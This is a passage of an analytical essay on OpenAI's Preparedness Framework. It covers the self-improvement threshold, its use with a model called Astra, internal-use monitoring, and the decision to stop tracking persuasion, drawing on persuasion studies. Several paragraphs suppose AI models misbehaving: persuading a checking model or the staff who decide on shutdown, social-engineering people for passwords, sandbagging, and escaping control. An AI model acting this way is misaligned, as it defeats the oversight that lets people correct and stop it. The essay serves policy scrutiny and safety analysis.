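- write fast low-level programs for OpenAI's own hardware
- shorten the training of a small language model on a single chip
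- improve a small open model in five hours, choosing its own data and methods
- compete on 72 machine-learning problems, mostly from public competitions

Astra scored 78.05% on the debugging test, or 32 of the 41 bugs. That was clearly better than Sol, but below the score that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability, so the threshold must be between 33 and 41 bugs. Astra also beat Sol at shortening the training run. OpenAI cautioned that success on a small training run doesn't show that a model could design and operate a very large one.

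These are sensible tests of skill, but none of them measures how much more OpenAI's researchers get done, which is what the High threshold describes. A model could fail on nine difficult bugs and still save each researcher half a day of work every day.

In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still choose the research priorities, judge the results and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

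OpenAI supported the claim with figures on how its research staff use AI agents. By mid-August, the median user used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or more than $150,000 over 250 working days. The heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 a day. Agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Until June, total agent time had been less than total human time.

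Whether this amounts to High depends on how much work an agent does in a day. If a typical agent day achieved about a third as much as a good mid-career engineer's day, 3.1 agent days would equal roughly one such engineer for each researcher, and the average would meet the definition. If it achieved a tenth as much, the average would fall far short. *Research acceleration* doesn't provide a comparison between agent days and engineer days. The definition also refers to *every* researcher, while usage is heavily concentrated among a minority.

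The best argument for the lower rating is that the agents needed a lot of help. Over six months, humans intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Planning the research still accounted for a tiny share of what the agents wrote. But the High threshold describes an assistant, and an engineer who asks a question or two during a day's work is still very useful.

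So the two announcements can both be true, because an intern is junior to a mid-career engineer, and a system that can do a few days' work may not do it reliably. But they put OpenAI close enough to High that the rating depends on unpublished judgements about how much the agents' work is worth. In an essay that OpenAI published in 2026, the author reports "a strong expectation", based on internal results, that the present speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. If that process reached Critical, OpenAI would presumably have noticed High first.

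### Who can check

OpenAI produced nearly all of the evidence on both sides of the intern question. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. It counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects. OpenAI is fairly candid about the limits of its evidence. It reports that researchers ran more experiments each in August than in any month since January 2025, but points out that it also had far more computing power. It expects overall progress to rise more slowly than figures like these.

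Outsiders have less evidence for judging self-improvement than for judging the other categories. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* found that the system card for GPT-5.5, an earlier model, listed outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity but none for self-improvement. For Astra, OpenAI again reports outside tests in biology, by SecureBio, and in cybersecurity, by Irregular, but only its own tests of self-improvement. Outsiders could repeat some of these because they use open models and public competitions, but they would need OpenAI's private experiments to repeat the debugging test, which is the one whose result OpenAI compares with the High threshold.

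In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring from within the company. The announcement's summary does not mention the pace of research. METR has already measured that at Anthropic using internal data, so measuring it at OpenAI would depend more on the company's permission than on a new method.

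### What each label triggers

A threshold is useful only if crossing it changes what the company does. Under OpenAI's 2025 guidelines, the two High labels have quite different consequences.

| What the label requires | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| High: security controls, such as protection of the model's weights | Yes | Yes |
| High: safeguards against misuse | Before external release | Not listed |
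| High: safeguards against misalignment | Before large-scale internal use | Not listed |
| Critical | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security controls | The same |

Security controls guard against theft but don't address the company's own use of the model, such as having it edit its successor's training code. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI lists safeguards against misalignment that would suit that use. They include showing that people and other AI systems can detect and stop harmful actions, and that restricted permissions keep the model from taking them. But reaching the High threshold for self-improvement doesn't by itself require these safeguards.

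There are two partial exceptions. Under the framework's general rule, a model rated High in any category needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the associated risk before it is deployed. OpenAI also lists a report on safeguards against misalignment as a possible response when a model has both a High rating and long-range autonomy. A cautious reviewer could use either provision to ask for more than the table requires, but a reviewer in a hurry could apply only the table.

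The requirements at Critical are identical and, at least on paper, much stricter. Astra's case was the first chance to see what "halt further development" means in practice. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published 11 days after the first warning, reports that some of Astra's training and testing was continuing under new security rules, while a significant number of other jobs were on hold until they met the rules. Astra's largest planned training run was also on hold until OpenAI restarted it on 28 August.

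A defender could reasonably say that this is what the framework asks for, since it requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI specified some within days and let work resume where staff could meet them. The objection is that the same company wrote the standard, decided it was good enough and judged its own compliance, all within a few weeks and with a valuable product waiting.

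In the week after 7 August, the chips allocated to Astra-class training fell by a further 59.2%, according to OpenAI, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had about a quarter of the chips in this group of jobs before the fall, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

Moving the chips to other models is mostly fine for a hacking threshold, because Astra is the danger and the other models are worse at hacking. For a self-improvement threshold, it could defeat the purpose. If a model reaches Critical and the lab stops training it, but researchers can still use the existing version to help build a different model, research continues at the faster pace. A halt would have to cover the company's use of the model as well as further work on it, and "halt further development" doesn't make clear whether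 it covers both.

The framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards in a given area if another developer releases a High or Critical model there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts rigorously, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the other developer. The critique calls this an escape hatch. For self-improvement, this exception may be harder to use than the critique suggests. Anyone with access to a competitor's hacking model can test it, but a competitor that had quintupled its pace of research could keep the model responsible to itself, and OpenAI would struggle to confirm the facts rigorously.

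### When the model stays inside the company

Checking for hacking skill at release makes sense because most potential attackers are outside the company, but release is a poor time to check for self-improvement. A lab could use a model for research for six months and build its successor without releasing either, so a pre-release review would never take place.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere what they expected. They held the interviews in August and September 2025. Seventeen of the 25 thought that companies or governments would increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. (On a narrower question, about whether labs would release models that meaningfully speed up AI research, half of the 20 who gave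 a clear answer expected labs to keep them internal, and a fifth expected public release.)

The most common reason for secrecy, given in 12 interviews, was that a lab wouldn't want to hand its competitors a tool for catching up. Ten interviewees mentioned the shortage of computing power. One former employee of a leading lab suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research that would cost $1 million in salaries, so selling that computing to customers would be a waste. Ten interviewees also mentioned labs' need for money, which is a reason against secrecy. A startup founder thought secrecy was less likely than people assume, because labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and investors want to see revenue.

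The sample is small and possibly unusual, since only 25 of the 182 people the researchers invited agreed to take part. So far the founder's argument has held up fairly well. OpenAI released Astra, which it called the most capable model it had broadly deployed. But the company had already used Astra internally, and a delay of a few months before public release matters more as research gets faster. At the Critical pace of four weeks per generation, a model that reached the public after 12 weeks would be three generations old.

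OpenAI's framework covers AI agents available only to staff if they represent a substantial advance in capability, and its Critical thresholds apply during development whether or not the company plans a release. However, a High rating for self-improvement adds no requirement to monitor the model or test its alignment before staff use it.

OpenAI did apply such safeguards to Astra. It encrypted the saved copies of the model, made it pass alignment tests before internal use and restricted that use at first. Monitors checked everything Astra did with tools and could page staff, who could stop the work. But OpenAI's stated reasons for protecting internal use were Astra's hacking skill and its ability to act autonomously. A model that was equally good at research but very poor at hacking would not have triggered the same response under the 2025 text.

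OpenAI has since made some of these precautions routine. In November, it described separate protections for three stages: sealed environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and measures against misuse at release. This suits self-improvement better than a single check before launch. If the monitors raise a serious alarm and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects the staff to pause the work. But the monitors check only for misbehaviour, so they wouldn't raise an alarm about a model that obediently helps its users finish the next model in four weeks.

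A rule suited to internal use would have to apply at regular intervals, or at the start of each large training run, and would require the company to report its pace of research even when it had nothing to release. The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether regulators should set red lines, but almost all favoured more transparency. OpenAI says the law should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. The companies would first need to agree on what to measure. A regulator couldn't use OpenAI's agent days and METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace alone to tell which company was moving faster.

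## Do the tests that keep self-improvement also exclude persuasion?

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, which researchers can measure with a chat window and a questionnaire, but it still tracks self-improvement, even though outsiders can hardly check how much a model speeds up the company's research. If the five tests led to that result, persuasion must do clearly worse than self-improvement on at least one test other than measurability.

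### The three capabilities side by side

OpenAI has published no test-by-test assessment of persuasion. The answers below are inferences from OpenAI's definitions and from the evidence about each capability.

| Test | Cyberattack | Self-improvement | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes: a gang could use a model to disable thousands of hospitals. | Yes: a lab could build dangerous models faster than it learns to control them. | Yes: a propagandist could talk people out of a vaccine during an epidemic. |
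| Measurable | Yes: a break-in either works or doesn't. | Partly: testers can score research tasks, but not easily the pace of a whole company. | Partly: testers can measure changed opinions, but not easily what a changed public would do. |
| Severe | Yes: patients could die in their thousands. | Only through what the new models, or the people who have them, go on to do. | Only through what the persuaded people go on to do. |
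| Net new | Yes, if amateurs could do what only a large gang could do in 2021. | Yes: no tool from 2021 could do a research engineer's job. | Probably: in 2021 nobody could cheaply hold a skilled private conversation with a million people. |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes: the hospitals lose their computers at once. | Possibly: people might never regain control of a system they had lost. | Doubtful: opinions can change back, though a war or an epidemic can't be undone. |

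Self-improvement and persuasion seem more similar to each other than to cyberattack, because both can be only partly measured and both do their worst damage indirectly. The case for treating them differently depends mostly on whether self-improvement is dangerous in itself and whether the harm from persuasion can be reversed.

### Whether self-improvement is a direct risk

Self-improvement sounds a lot like those Research Categories, such as sandbagging, that "do not cause direct risks themselves" but could weaken OpenAI's safeguards.

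The framework's table of thresholds strengthens the resemblance. Beside each threshold, OpenAI states the risk of severe harm. For High biological capability, the risk is more frequent terrorist attacks, and for High cybersecurity, more cyberattacks. For High self-improvement, OpenAI describes only an early sign of acceleration and a deadline for its own safety work, with no harm to anyone. For Critical self-improvement, the risk is that new dangers appear faster than OpenAI's oversight can deal with them, which is close to saying that the capability undermines safeguards.

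OpenAI answers that a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration in AI research is a distinct and potentially irremediable risk. The claim that it is distinct is fairly convincing, because a model that sandbags can only hide abilities it already has, whereas faster research produces models with new ones. OpenAI also lists loss of human control over the AI system as a possible result, which would be a disaster even if nobody ever used the system for hacking or bioweapons.

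The second half needs more support. A lab that finds its research running too fast can stop the acceleration by switching off the agents, but it can't recall a stolen model or regain control of one that has escaped. The irreversible harm is therefore a possible result of acceleration, which OpenAI allows for with the word "potentially". That is sensible in a document about preparing for disasters, but persuasion might also lead to something irreversible.

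### Whether persuasion can be undone

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz looked for a technical reason to exclude persuasion and found only the fifth test, on instantaneous or irremediable harm. (OpenAI's own wording points at least as much to severity.) He had some sympathy for the test, because a company has less need to prepare for a harm that society can deal with after it starts. But he argued that society might fail to deal with persuasion, because the people who would have to stop it might be persuaded not to.

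OpenAI's 2023 framework had set the Critical level for persuasion at a model that could "convince almost anyone" to act on a belief against their natural interest. Such a model could presumably convince its testers, and perhaps other AI systems, that it was well below Critical. Mowshowitz thought it absurd to leave society to deal with such a model, which it couldn't do even with warning.

He also thought the problem would start well below the Critical level, which is harder to assess. A model that wins over a third of the people it talks to leaves the other two thirds free to object, along with journalists, courts and rival campaigns that have their own models. To protect itself, it would have to persuade either nearly everyone or the few people who could intervene, such as the staff who decide whether to shut it down. The second seems much more likely, and it doesn't require mass persuasion.

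OpenAI came close to covering that case. Its definition of long-range autonomy, one of the Research Categories, includes "successful social engineering attacks when needed", in which the model tricks people into helping it. A model that talks an engineer into giving it a password, for example, is using persuasion to get past a safeguard.

### The argument over dropping it

OpenAI's main argument was that many problems with AI persuasion need societal solutions. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, collected reactions for *Fortune* the day after the change.

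An AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI, who spoke anonymously, thought it reasonable to deal with disinformation through terms of service, because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release. He also called persuasion more amorphous and ambivalent than help with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack. Persuasion can do good, and Goldman and Kahn mention research from Cornell and MIT in which chatbots got people to question conspiracy theories. Few would want a company to suppress that skill. But biology is ambivalent too, since the same laboratory advice can help someone make a vaccine or a weapon, and OpenAI still tracks it.

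Courtney Radsch, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, said OpenAI's decision to downgrade persuasion ignored context, because persuasion might be existentially dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, or people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, who used to run the Allen Institute for AI, called the downgrade a mistake given the growing persuasive power of language models, and wondered whether OpenAI was just chasing revenue. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about a pattern in which companies lower the priority of a risk just as their models approach it.

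OpenAI's later conduct counts somewhat against Bogen's suspicion. The company kept cybersecurity on its list, and in September 2026 it declared its own flagship model Critical in that category, even though this hurt the company considerably. Radsch's objection is harder to answer because it isn't really about the tests. It is terrible when a chatbot talks a lonely teenager into self-harm, but OpenAI's framework would count that harm only if it happened to thousands of people. Someone who agrees with Radsch should want a different definition of severe harm, or a different policy for harms to individuals.

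### Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the threshold covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". In the framework's April 2026 version, Google DeepMind describes the risk as misuse that "could reasonably result in large scale harm".

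The two companies chose their categories by different methods. Google DeepMind traces the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then sets each threshold at the minimum capability a model would need to cause that harm. The harm does not have to be immediate or permanent, so a slow campaign to mislead investors could qualify. The European code of practice goes further by requiring companies that sign it to always assess manipulation.

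A threshold for harmful manipulation is easier to write than to test. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies that Google DeepMind ran with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers first had to separate manipulation from ordinary persuasion. They defined beneficial persuasion as using facts to help people make choices in their own interest, and manipulation as exploiting emotional or cognitive weaknesses to trick people into harmful choices.

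Participants might make simulated investments or choose between dietary supplements. Some dealt with a model instructed to manipulate them, some with a model given no explicit instructions to do so, and others with no AI. The models used manipulative tactics most often when told to. They were least effective on health, and success in one area did not predict success in another.

That last result is a problem for anyone who wants a single threshold. A company could find that its model is poor at selling useless supplements and still not know whether the model could start a run on a bank. King calls the threshold exploratory and warns that behaviour in a laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it. OpenAI also used the word "exploratory" for its approach to manipulation in its document for regulators, so the companies agree about how immature the measurements are but disagree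 about whether to have a threshold in the meantime.

Having a threshold also doesn't make a company's models reluctant to persuade. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, tested whether models would try to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied. Gemini 3 Pro, made by Google, the company with the manipulation threshold, complied with nearly every request, without any trick to get around its safeguards. This result gives some support to OpenAI's decision to handle persuasion through rules about behaviour, although a model's refusals don't show what it could do for someone who got past them.

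### AI against champion debaters

In April 2025, the critics had to argue mostly from what models might soon be able to do. The evidence is now much better, at least for conversations between a model and one person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants.

In three of them, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with a person or an AI model trying to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. To help the human side, the researchers let the debaters, who included four world champions, pick the issues, paid them for an average of eight hours of research and offered prizes of up to £1,000.

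The table gives the results in points on the 100-point scale, compared with the control group.

| Human persuaders | Number | Change they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Afterwards, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations, but they still lost by 4.1 points.

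The debaters matched the AI's persuasiveness only when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' speed and message length. Without the limit, the AI sent messages of almost 300 words in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. The limit cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The number of claims predicted how much participants' views shifted better than the number of *accurate* claims did. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false.

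So the models won largely by making more claims, which doesn't fit neatly into Google DeepMind's distinction. A model that makes 37 claims, several of them wrong, can change people's beliefs without frightening them or exploiting their loneliness. A tester who counted only manipulative tactics might pass such a model, but would notice its effect by measuring how much beliefs changed.

The fourth experiment tested whether people would act. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for that charity for years. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

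### What remained ten months later

The follow-up is the most useful part for the fifth test. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all participants back, and 2,782 people from the three opinion experiments rated their proposals again, five to ten months after the conversation. Among these people, the AI's effect shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

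This is good evidence for OpenAI's side. About 85% of the AI's effect on opinions wore off without anybody setting out to correct it. (Hackenburg and colleagues had not registered this analysis in advance, and people who come back may differ from those who don't, although the AI's lead over the human persuaders held up when they adjusted for this.)

But a changed opinion can cause harm before it changes back. Someone who refuses a vaccine in March and regrets it in December may have caught the disease in June. A campaign could hold its conversations in the last week before a vote, and the result would stand even after most voters returned to their old views. The experiments also didn't test what happens when someone talks to a persuasive model every day. Repetition might sustain the effect, or people might get bored and stop listening.

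### Models that persuade other models

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's February 2026 report gives much higher numbers. Liu and colleagues had ten models try to change another AI model's attitude, and success rates ranged from 82.2% to 98.8%. The rates for manipulating the other model's vote ranged from 65.3% to 94.4%.

These figures say almost nothing about people. In the attitude experiment, any movement in the intended direction counted as a success, however small. The targets were also models that developers had trained to be agreeable, and Liu and colleagues themselves blame a tendency to comply. When they trained two small models to hold their ground, using records of how people resist persuasion, the average shift fell by 62% in one and 49% in the other. A large part of the original result was evidently the target's weakness. (An earlier experiment by the laboratory did use human participants.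 It found that more capable models were generally more persuasive, and that weaker ones sometimes hardened people's original views.)

The rankings also conflict. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 came last at changing attitudes and first at manipulating votes. As in Google DeepMind's studies of investments and supplements, a company's estimate of its model's persuasiveness would depend on which test it ran.

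The results may matter more inside an AI company than in an election. If a lab uses one model to check another's changes to the lab's training code, a model that can persuade its checker to approve a bad change weakens the lab's oversight. Persuasion would then be part of the danger from self-improvement, even if no voter changed their mind.

### From one conversation to a whole country

Suppose 10 million people vote in a referendum, and one side is losing by 51% to 49%. It needs to win over slightly more than 100,000 opponents. If one conversation in four changed a vote, and the change lasted until polling day, the losing side would need about 400,000 conversations. At 14 minutes each, that comes to about 93,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 50 full-time canvassers.

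A rich campaign could have paid for that in 2021. With AI, a poor campaign, or a foreign government with no canvassers in the country, could hold the same conversations in a few days. That could be enough under OpenAI's "net new" test, because the test takes account of who can achieve an outcome and at what cost.

The main difficulty is finding 400,000 opponents who will spend 14 minutes typing to a stranger about politics, since the participants in the experiments were paid volunteers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are, so reach may matter more than skill. They also studied only text, and only persuaders the participants didn't know. Their results show that a model can persuade better than an expert in one conversation, but not whether anyone could use this to cause harm on a national scale.

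Hundreds of millions of people already talk to AI companies' general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a developer could sway a public debate by deciding which positions its models will argue for. OpenAI's restrictions on political campaigning may stop a customer from doing this, but they are much weaker protection against OpenAI itself.

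### The choice behind the tests

OpenAI treats the two capabilities differently mainly because of which harms it chooses to count. Self-improvement would have trouble passing tests that covered only direct harm, since faster research injures nobody until someone uses the results or loses control of them. OpenAI's threat model for self-improvement therefore requires the tests to cover harm through later steps too. But by that standard, persuasion could also lead to thousands of deaths, through the epidemic or through a war that a deceived public supports. Both paths are speculative, and researchers have measured the early steps of each much better than the later ones.

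The damage from losing control of a very capable AI system could be permanent, while most of the measured change in people's opinions faded within ten months. That is a fair reason to rank self-improvement above persuasion, but it would also have been a fair reason to make persuasion a Research Category instead of dropping it.

Whether persuasion is excluded depends more on whether political harm counts as severe than on any of the five tests. OpenAI's definition of severe harm leaves out disruption of the social and political order, which was the reason Shevlane and colleagues listed persuasion. In a footnote, OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size. That justifies requiring a great deal of harm, but it doesn't explain why a loss of $200 billion should count when the end of free elections in a large country might not.
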